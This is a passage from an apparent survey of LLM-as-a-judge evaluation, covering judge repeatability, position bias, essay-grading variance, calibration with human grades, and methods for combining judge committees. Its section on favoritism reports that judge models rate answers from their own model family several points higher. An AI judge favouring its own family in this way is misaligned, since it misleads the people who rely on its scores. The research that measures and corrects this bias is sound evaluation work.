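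Other critics questioned the explanation for the effect of length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that a model can make a plausible case for more of the answer options in a long chain of thought than in a short one. The link between length and variation would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that a single number doesn't distinguish between models that lose track of an earlier instruction, models that fail to look for information they need, and models with the wrong values. It proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the model acts, to see which failures disappear, but reports no results.

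The paper's team conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety. One reply suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team revised its blog post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, but stood by the finding about length.

That finding is good evidence that the errors of 2025 models varied more between runs when the models reasoned for longer, but it's much weaker evidence about the goals of future systems. Another commenter made the best argument for a connection, reasoning that a system with strong general skills and a wrong goal should fail consistently, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against the idea that AI systems will be like that. Even this commenter thought it would be well calibrated to call the evidence "extremely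 weak".

### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Language models that grade other models' work are easier to check, because people can grade the same work. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compares two small judge models with nine human raters. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The raters and the judges scored each response from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times.

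| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama was more repeatable than the other judge but less accurate. Its three scores for a response had an average standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but they were 23 points too high on average. Correcting this bias would not fix its mathematics scores, which had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.03, compared with 0.59 on factual questions).

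Disagreement among the human raters can't explain these gaps, because the scores of any two raters had an average correlation of 0.97. That is high for open-ended answers, and far above the 0.05 among the markers of Yeadon and colleagues' physics essays. The study doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a low setting would account for much of their consistency. It also covers only two judges, both old, small models.

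Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from their 21 judges, each verdict a choice between two answers. For 17 judges, they repeated the verdicts three to five times and swapped the order of the answers. The table shows four judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Repeatability is 1 if a judge always gives the same verdict. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

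| Judge | Repeatability | Verdict changes when the order is swapped | Matches the answer key | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2% | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2% | 96% | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 37% | 65% | 0.29 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 16% | 87% | 0.72 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3 8B gave equally repeatable answers, but Gemini was nearly always right and Qwen was not much better than a coin toss. MiniMax M2.7 changed its answers more often than Qwen but was far more accurate. An evaluator who chose a judge by repeatability alone might well have picked Qwen.

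Part of Qwen's problem was position bias, a preference for the answer in a particular position. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of answers that experts had compared, every answer appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen's choices were 19 percentage points from an even split, but its repeatability was 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a position bias of 12.5 points and a repeatability of 0.988. Repeating a prompt can't reveal this bias because the answers stay in the same positions.

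Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency-bias paradox, but of the eight judges with a repeatability above 0.95 on MT-Bench, only these two also had a position bias above 10 points. All the judges ran with their reasoning switched off or reduced as far as possible, so the figures may not hold for judges that reason before deciding.

A judge's ranking also depends on what its verdicts are compared with. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which records what human experts preferred, and 20th on JudgeBench, which records which answer is correct. The MT-Bench kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences could move a judge several places. Still, Llama's kappa fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench, which suggests that it was better at predicting people's preferences than at finding errors.

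In one of the study's headline results, the judges matched the human verdicts on MT-Bench 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was about 39 points lower on average. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but most of it probably arises because the percentages leave out pairs that the experts called a tie. With three equally common verdicts (either answer, or a tie), correcting 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of about 0.77, whereas the best judge scored 0.51.

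### How much of a grade comes from the judge

Sunkavalli's audit of 12 essay judges shows how much repetition could reduce the disagreement between grades. It covers the 977 Brazilian essays and 1,400 English ones. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The safeguard is weaker than usual here because Sunkavalli controlled the original record, and the public copy went online only after the data collection.

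Every judge graded every Brazilian essay three times, so Sunkavalli could divide the variance of the grades according to its source.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Some judges being harsher than others | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judges being harsher on some topics | 245 | 1.0% |
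| Judges disagreeing about particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Differences between runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Ideally, all the variation would come from the essays and their topics. The other four sources add up to 9,641, and repeated runs can reduce only the last of them. A school that picked one of these judges at random and ran it an unlimited number of times would remove about a fifth of the unwanted variance.

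The usual measure of reproducibility gives a much more favorable impression. For one judge and k runs it is

φ = essay variance / (essay variance + run variance/k)

With the figures in the table, φ for a single run is 13,716/(13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88. Nine of the judges reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. The formula has no term for harshness, so a judge could take 189 points off every essay without lowering its φ. Lowering the temperature would also have raised φ without correcting the judges' harshness.

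The judges' harshness varied over a range of 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. In the next table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared difference from the human grade, after averaging three runs. The last column shows the error left after removing each judge's average difference from the human grades, using the same formula for bias and variance.

| Judge | Average difference from human grades | Correlation with human grades | Runs needed for φ of 0.80 | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
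|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 1 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 2 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 1 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 1 | 243 | 153 |

A constant difference in scores doesn't affect correlation, which is why the correlations for all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56 despite their very different averages. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the 12 before the correction and the smallest after it, when Llama 3.3 70B had the largest. A school ranking essays could therefore reasonably choose a different judge from a school applying a fixed pass mark.

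More runs would also leave most of the error in the last column. A typical judge's remaining squared error is about 25,000, and differences between runs account for only about 600 of that after three runs. The rest comes from the judge's opinions of particular essays and from errors in the human grades.

### How good are the human grades?

The Brazilian grades came from websites where students submit practice essays. Each essay has one set of grades, with no record of who gave them. The claim that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too harsh therefore assumes that these unknown graders were right on average. The 219-point range doesn't depend on their grades, because it comes from comparing judges that graded the same essays.

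The English essays provide a better standard, since two trained raters graded each one. On average, the two raters differed by about 1% of the scale or less, while the most lenient and the harshest judge differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with one pair of raters exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, harshness varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as among the raters. Sunkavalli predicted that the best judge would be about as accurate as a second trained rater, but this was true for only one of the four sets of English essays.

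### When a new version changes the bias

A bias stays constant under repeated sampling only as long as the model is unchanged. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. A positive number means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of judge | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
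| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce, and they did not all go in the same direction. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 from one year to the next, its students' average would appear to fall by 133 points even if their writing was just as good. Repeated runs would not reveal the problem, because each version grades consistently from run to run. All the judges ran on one company's platform, so some of the change may come from the software that serves the models.

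Agreement with human grades clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only harshness to shift. Monitoring agreement would therefore catch some changes, but grading a fixed set of essays with the old and new versions works better. In simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, and the 19-point change needed about 100. Saving the old version's grades is wise because a provider may withdraw that version, and Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

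### Correcting a judge with human grades

The simplest remedy for a constant bias is calibration. People grade a sample of essays, known as anchors, and the evaluator calculates the average difference between the judge's grades and theirs, then subtracts it from the judge's later grades. Sunkavalli tested this on other essays from the same collection, in an analysis that was not pre-registered. The typical error, averaged over the judges, fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so 10 anchors gave more than three quarters of the benefit of 100. A correction that also stretched or compressed the judge's scale reduced the error to 154, but the difference was too small to be sure this correction was better.

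Calibrating each version separately also corrects for the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. With 100 anchors, it removed the false 133-point drop on average, although a single school's result could still be off by about 13 points either way.

Calibration worked much less well for pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, and taking the human grades as correct, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong because subtracting a constant from every score can't correct errors that vary from essay to essay.

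A judge's harshness can also depend on the quality of the essay. On average, the judges gave the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points more than the human graders did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Some of this difference arises only because the essays with the highest human grades include many that the graders happened to overrate. Sunkavalli checked for this by sorting the English essays by one rater's grades and measuring the judges' errors against the other's. The pattern held on two of the four sets, was absent on one and reversed on the other. Where it holds, adjusting every grade by the same amount still leaves weak essays graded too high or strong ones too low.

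Anchors may not carry over to a different marking scheme, either. When the judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall grade instead of five separate ones, some became much harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human grades. A calibrated judge will also have any bias of the people who graded the anchors. If they are 20 points too generous, its grades will be about 20 points too high, however many anchors they grade.

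## How a committee's scores are combined

Correcting a judge with anchors requires human grades and removes only the judge's average bias. Another approach is to combine the marks of a committee. This reduces the effect of errors that only one judge makes, but simple ways of combining marks can't remove an error that all the judges share.

### Five rules applied to one table

Suppose judges A, B and C mark the same five essays out of 100, and the pass mark is 60.

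| Essay | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 58 | 46 | 56.7 | 58 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 56 | 65.3 | 70 |
| 3 | 58 | 74 | 66 | 66.0 | 66 |
| 4 | 62 | 66 | 26 | 51.3 | 62 |
| 5 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 50.7 | 54 |

A majority vote turns each mark into a pass or a fail and takes the more common verdict. The median is the middle mark, and with an odd number of judges it reaches the pass mark exactly when most of them pass the essay. The two rules therefore make the same pass/fail decisions, but the median can also rank the essays. The mean depends on how far apart the marks are. Essay 4 received two narrow passes and a 26 from C, so it passes by the median and fails by the mean. The mean is the better rule here if C noticed a serious flaw, and the median is better if C misread the essay.

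An accuracy-weighted vote gives more weight to judges who were right more often on work whose correct result is known. Suppose A was right on 90% of earlier essays, and B and C on 70% each. If the judges err independently and passes are as common as fails, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for A and 0.85 for each of the others. A outweighs B and C together, so the weighted vote follows A on every essay. Some evaluators use p itself as the weight. With three judges who are all better than chance, that weighted vote always matches the majority, because any two weights above 0.5 add up to more than 1, and the third weight can't exceed 1.

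The Dawid-Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates how accurate the judges are without any known answers. It guesses the true labels, uses them to estimate each judge's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats until nothing changes. The full method gives each label a probability and estimates separately how often a judge fails good essays and passes bad ones. A simplified version, with firm labels and one accuracy per judge, works like this on the five essays:

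1. The majority verdicts serve as the first labels: fail, pass, pass, pass, fail.
2. B agrees with four of these labels, and A and C with three each. Their estimated accuracies are therefore 80%, 60% and 60%.
3. On essay 5, only B gave a pass. If the essay deserves to pass, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.128. If it deserves to fail, the chance is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.072. The label changes to a pass, while the same calculation leaves the other four labels alone.
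4. B now matches all five labels, and A and C match only two each. From here on, B's verdicts decide every label, and the method stops.

| Rule | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote or median | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Mean | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Dawid-Skene | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |

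Only essay 2 gets the same result under every rule. The weighted vote gives more weight to A because of A's record, while Dawid-Skene gives more weight to B because B agreed most often with the other judges. Agreement is a sign of skill only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If two judges passed every long essay regardless of quality, their agreement would raise Dawid-Skene's estimates of their accuracy.

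Five essays are also far too few for Dawid-Skene. With a five-point scale, the full method has to estimate 20 probabilities for each judge. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, drew 100 random committees of five from a pool of ten models and compared their combined scores with human ratings of summaries, chatbot replies and translations. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the mean on all three datasets with 50 items, but slightly better with all the items (360 to 19,725, depending on the dataset). On the summaries, its correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.514 with 50 items to 0.561 with all of them, while the mean's rose from 0.518 to 0.543.

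Ahn's own method needs only five numbers per judge on a five-point scale. Four are thresholds for how good an item must be to earn each higher score, so a 4 from a harsh judge can count for more than a 4 from a lenient one. The fifth measures how sharply the judge's scores rise with quality. The method's correlation was higher than the mean's on every dataset, but by no more than 0.03.

### Harsh judges and missing marks

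Averaging raw marks mixes the quality of the essays with the harshness of the judges. In the table, A's marks average 62, B's 66 and C's 46. If we replaced C with a judge who gave every essay 18 points more, each essay's mean would rise by 6 points, and essay 1 would pass without having improved.

The ranking would stay the same, because C marked every essay. When marks are missing, harshness affects the ranking too. If C's mark for essay 5 were missing, the essay's mean would rise from 50.7 to 58, and it would move from last place to third. Marks can easily go missing, since models sometimes refuse a request or return an answer that the software can't read.

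Evaluators can correct for harshness by standardizing each judge's marks, which means subtracting the judge's average and dividing by the standard deviation. The division matters because C's marks are two and a half times as spread out as the others', which gives C the most influence on the raw mean. After standardizing, essay 2 averages +0.94 and essay 3 averages +0.71, so essay 2 takes first place from essay 3.

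Standardizing also loses information. Every judge's average becomes zero, however good the essays are, so the results can't show whether an essay deserves to pass or whether this year's essays are better than last year's. If the judges marked different batches, subtracting their averages removes any real difference in quality between the batches. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise, because a judge who gives nearly everyone a 70 may have no good reason for the occasional 71. Anchors graded by people avoid the first two problems because they show how each judge's marks relate to a fixed standard.

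Taking the median is a simpler way to protect against a single harsh or lenient judge. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses the median of three judges from different developers for this reason. But if two of the three are harsh, the median will still be too low.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for committees comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, all are equally competent, and they vote independently, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then the majority's accuracy increases with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

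If nine judges are each right 68% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time. That figure is the sum of the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes, which are about 0.192, 0.272, 0.248, 0.132 and 0.031. With three such judges, the majority would be right about 76% of the time.

The result depends on all three premises. If each judge were right only 45% of the time, a majority of nine would be right just 38% of the time. If competence varies, a committee can be less accurate than its best member. With independent judges who are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, as in the essay example, the majority is right 87% of the time. If all nine judges always made the same mistakes, the committee would be no more accurate than any one of them.

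### The first panel of evaluators

Later papers usually trace the use of committees to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), although one earlier paper had combined several large models. At the time, most evaluators used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the only judge. Verga and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, proposed a panel of three smaller models from different families: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

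"Replacing Judges with Juries" compares a panel of models with GPT-4 and with each of the panel's own members. In five tests, the judges checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, and the panel took the most common verdict. Three used simple questions (from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and two used questions that require several searches (from HotpotQA and Bamboogle). A sixth test used 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers. In that test, the panel averaged its members' scores, which ranged from 1 to 5. The table shows agreement with human annotators on the simple questions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

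| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at about an eighth to a seventh of the price. But most of that advantage didn't come from combining votes, since Haiku alone did nearly as well as the panel on two sets and slightly better on HotpotQA. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was also partly due to the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

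Combining scores helped more on Chatbot Arena. The panel's ranking of models correlated at 0.917 with the public's, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4, although the ranking covered only a few models.

### Committees against the best single judge

A committee needs to beat the best single judge available, not just its average member. Kohli (2026) made this comparison in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers. For the first three datasets, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators gave.

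| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Accuracy-weighted vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge was clearly ahead on three datasets, and the choice of combining rule made little difference. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged about 68% accuracy, but their majority vote reached only 72% because they tended to make the same mistakes. Weighting votes by accuracy barely helped because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, which made the weights nearly equal.

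These figures somewhat favor the best single judge over the committee, because Kohli picked that judge after seeing the answers. The best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI but Qwen3-32B on MNLI, where Claude scored 68.3%, almost four points below the committee. A committee protects against choosing a poor judge when there are no labels, but an evaluator with some labeled items can find the best judge for the task and may not need a committee.

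In other studies, the benefit of combining scores also depends on the task and the judges. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tests how well models rate debate speeches. It found that combining three weak judges improved their results by about 5 points, while combining strong ones had no effect. *GPBam* cites a study of German law exams in which a committee of three models agreed with expert marks more closely than its best member did. When the judges had the full grading materials, the gain was as much as 0.15 on a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily than small ones.

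The most accurate judges don't necessarily make the most accurate committee, because a strong judge adds little if another member already makes the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with the five or seven most accurate of 32 models and tried swapping up to two of them. On all four of their datasets, they found a committee that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd.

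### Modeling the causes of shared errors

If every judge gives longer answers higher scores, the committee's average will also be higher for longer answers, however many judges it has. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to remove such influences without human labels. The method uses how the judges' scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many judges. One of these factors should be answer quality, and the others may be features such as length. The method then combines the scores according to how strongly each judge responds to the quality factor.

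It is hard to tell which factor represents quality. The version for numerical scores assumes that quality has the strongest influence on the judges as a group. If length influenced them more, the method would treat length as quality and adjust the scores in the wrong direction. When this assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor.

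In tests on 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine numbers. Compared with the ordinary mean on the same dataset, the error fell by 9%.

A second version of CARE beat both majority vote and averaging on all six datasets with two-way choices, with gains over majority vote of 3 to 21 percentage points. The version for numerical scores did worse than majority vote on three of the six, so an evaluator has to choose the right version. Dawid-Skene also did worse than majority vote on three. On a dataset where judges had to pick the more helpful of two answers, Dawid-Skene's accuracy was 55%, compared with 70% for majority vote and 78% for the second version of CARE.

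In Ahn's separate experiment with different judges, CARE was no better than the mean with 50 items, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.003 to 0.016 higher than the mean's with all the items. The larger gains may therefore depend on having many judges, or weak ones that are easily swayed by features such as length.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) directly models the tendency of judges to vote together, using a formula that physicists developed for interacting magnets. It argues against simpler models because language models overlap in too many ways, such as training data, design and prompts, to fit into neat groups of similar judges.

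### Using disagreement as a sign of doubt

A committee can be useful even if its combined score is no better than a single judge's, because disagreement may show which items a person should check. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Sending the split decisions to people would catch most of the errors, but about one in eleven of the unanimous verdicts would still be wrong.

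In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested whether disagreement among judges can identify wrong majority verdicts, using five benchmarks and 5 to 17 judges. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes. The AUROC for separating wrong verdicts from right ones ranged from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.74. On the knowledge test MMLU, the majority was wrong on 23% of all items but on only 10% of the half with the least disagreement. On LLMEval², a small set of paired answers, the same selection lowered the error rate only from 21% to 20%.

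An evaluator needs to check whether agreement among committee members predicts correct answers, just as with agreement among one model's own samples, by comparing the error rates of unanimous and split decisions on similar items with known answers. The committee's overall accuracy doesn't show this, because a committee can be accurate overall and still be unanimous on most of its mistakes.

Ba and colleagues also looked for signs that judges may be wrong even when they agree. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge chose the same answer but people preferred the other. The judges' verdicts were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, so a score that included this sensitivity flagged the item. Their combined score had an average AUROC of 0.70 across the five benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for vote entropy alone.

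### Protecting against favoritism

Committees can also reduce the effect of a judge that favors its own answers or those of related models. Such favoritism is hard to measure, since a judge may rate those answers highly simply because they are good. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from the same families, though no judge rated its own answers. Comparing how a Qwen judge treated Qwen's answers and those of other families suggested a bias of 16 points, but much of that arose because Qwen's answers were better.

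The solution was to compare different judges' choices between the same answers. The Qwen judge chose Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. By this measure, the judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Newer judges may behave differently, because the models tested are now old and reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in more than half of the comparisons.

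Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a stronger test, with requirements that a program could check. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the judges' favoritism toward their own answers but did not eliminate it. The vote was at least as accurate as each individual judge.

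Some favoritism remains after a committee's scores are averaged. If one of five judges adds 8 points to its own family's answers, the committee's mean for those answers rises by 1.6 points, though the median may not change. If all five judges do this, every family on the committee gains 1.6 points in the mean over a family with no judge. To show that a committee is fair, an evaluator needs to check whether a model's score changes when judges from its family are removed, ideally on tasks with known correct answers.

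Excluding a model's relatives whenever the committee scores that model would remove this advantage, but different models would then have different judges. As with the missing mark for essay 5, a model could gain because its harshest judge was absent. In an analysis of medical answers, Pombal and colleagues corrected for such differences in harshness by measuring how far each judge's scores for each model were from a committee's, then subtracting that judge's average difference across all the models. After this correction, GPT-5 still scored its own answers more than 4 points out of 100 too high relative to the committee.

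## How many independent opinions a committee contains

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges err independently, but the errors of real judges are correlated. A committee's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the whole committee.

### Counting independent votes

Record each judge's result on an item as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these results have the same variance v for each of the k judges, and an average correlation of r between one judge and another. The variance of the committee's average error is then

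v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The divisor is the design effect used to correct for pooling runs, with judges in place of runs. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, so their votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 17% if their errors had a correlation of 0.391.

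| Judges | Effective votes, r = 0.1 | Effective votes, r = 0.2 | Effective votes, r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| unlimited | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

The last row is 1/r, the upper limit on the number of independent opinions a committee can contain, unless new members lower the average correlation. Halving the correlation among nine judges increases the number of independent opinions more than adding any number of similar judges.

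The correlation has to be between the judges' errors. Two perfect judges would give perfectly correlated scores, because both would track real differences in quality. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges and concludes that such committees can't exceed about 2.0 effective votes at the lower correlation or 1.4 at the higher. It seems to correlate the scores themselves, in which case those limits are too low.

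The effective number also doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that committees with the same correlations between pairs of models can differ in how often all their models fail together. The table shows two committees of three judges on 100 items with two possible answers. In both committees, each judge is wrong on 30 items and any two judges are both wrong on 15, so both have 1.9 effective votes.

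| | First committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 55 | 40 |
| One wrong | 0 | 45 |
| Two wrong | 45 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 15 |
| Majority right | 55 | 85 |

The first committee is much less accurate than any of its members, while the second is much more accurate than any of its own. An evaluator who has labeled items should therefore measure the committee's accuracy directly, and use the effective number to judge whether adding members of the same kind would help.

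### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli's committee contained nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It barely beat its best member on MNLI and lost to its best member on the other three datasets. The effective number of votes was about two on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Committee's accuracy | Simulated independent committee | Shortfall in points |
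|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 22.0 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 14.0 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 7.6 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51 items, the judges all chose the same wrong label, so 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. For independent judges of the same quality, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

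The simulated committee shows how well the same judges could have done if their errors had been independent. For each correct label, such as "contradiction", Kohli counted how often each judge gave each possible label, with separate counts for items with low, moderate and high disagreement among the human annotators. For every item, a program then drew nine votes at random from these frequencies, one per judge, and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated judges made each kind of mistake as often as the real ones, but one judge's mistake on an item no longer made another's more likely.

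The 94% for MNLI is higher than the 87% that Condorcet's theorem gives for nine judges who are each right 68% of the time, because that calculation assumes two possible answers. MNLI has three labels, so wrong votes can split between the two incorrect labels, and the correct label can win with four of the nine votes.

### Why better combining rules recovered so little

Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the real committee and the simulated one. The best result was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid-Skene raised accuracy by 0.8 points out of a possible 7.6. Kohli also tried choosing weights that minimize correlated error. This closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%, so Kohli judged it unstable and left it out of the headline figure.

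Most of the missing accuracy was on items that at least one judge got right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* points out that a rule that selects one judge's answer can't be right when all the judges are wrong, which sets a ceiling of 94.9% on MNLI. The majority was wrong on 280 items, and at least one judge had the right answer on 229 of those. The rules failed because the votes didn't show which judge was right. When six judges share a mistake, their votes look the same as six correct votes, and giving an accurate judge extra weight helps only if that judge tends to be right when the others are wrong.

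*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Ambiguous and difficult items

On three of Kohli's datasets, the "correct" label is the one that most of 100 annotators chose, and many of the items are ambiguous. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If annotators split 49 to 48 between two labels, the choice of correct label is close to arbitrary, but judges that all choose the other label are all counted as wrong, which inflates the correlation of their errors. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the most disputed third, and on average 35% of the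 annotators had given the same answer as the committee.

But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. The committee was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 clearer items, and to 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

Item difficulty is harder to rule out. Judges can make independent errors on each item and still have correlated errors over the whole test, because some items are harder for all of them. The simulation accounts for difficulty only by sorting items into three broad groups according to how much people disagreed on them. Suppose that within one group, each judge has a 90% chance of being right on half the items and a 46% chance on the rest. The simulation would give each judge a 68% chance on every item and, with two possible answers, predict 87% accuracy for nine judges. Their actual accuracy would be 70%, even though they erred independently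 on each item.

Kohli checked this with ten levels of difficulty instead of three. Shared difficulty then explained 13.5% of the shortfall on MNLI, up from 6.8%, and as much as a third on another dataset. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement may also be a poor guide to which items are difficult for models. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that the judges work in similar ways, but better evidence that adding similar judges won't help, because a new judge would probably do badly on the same items.

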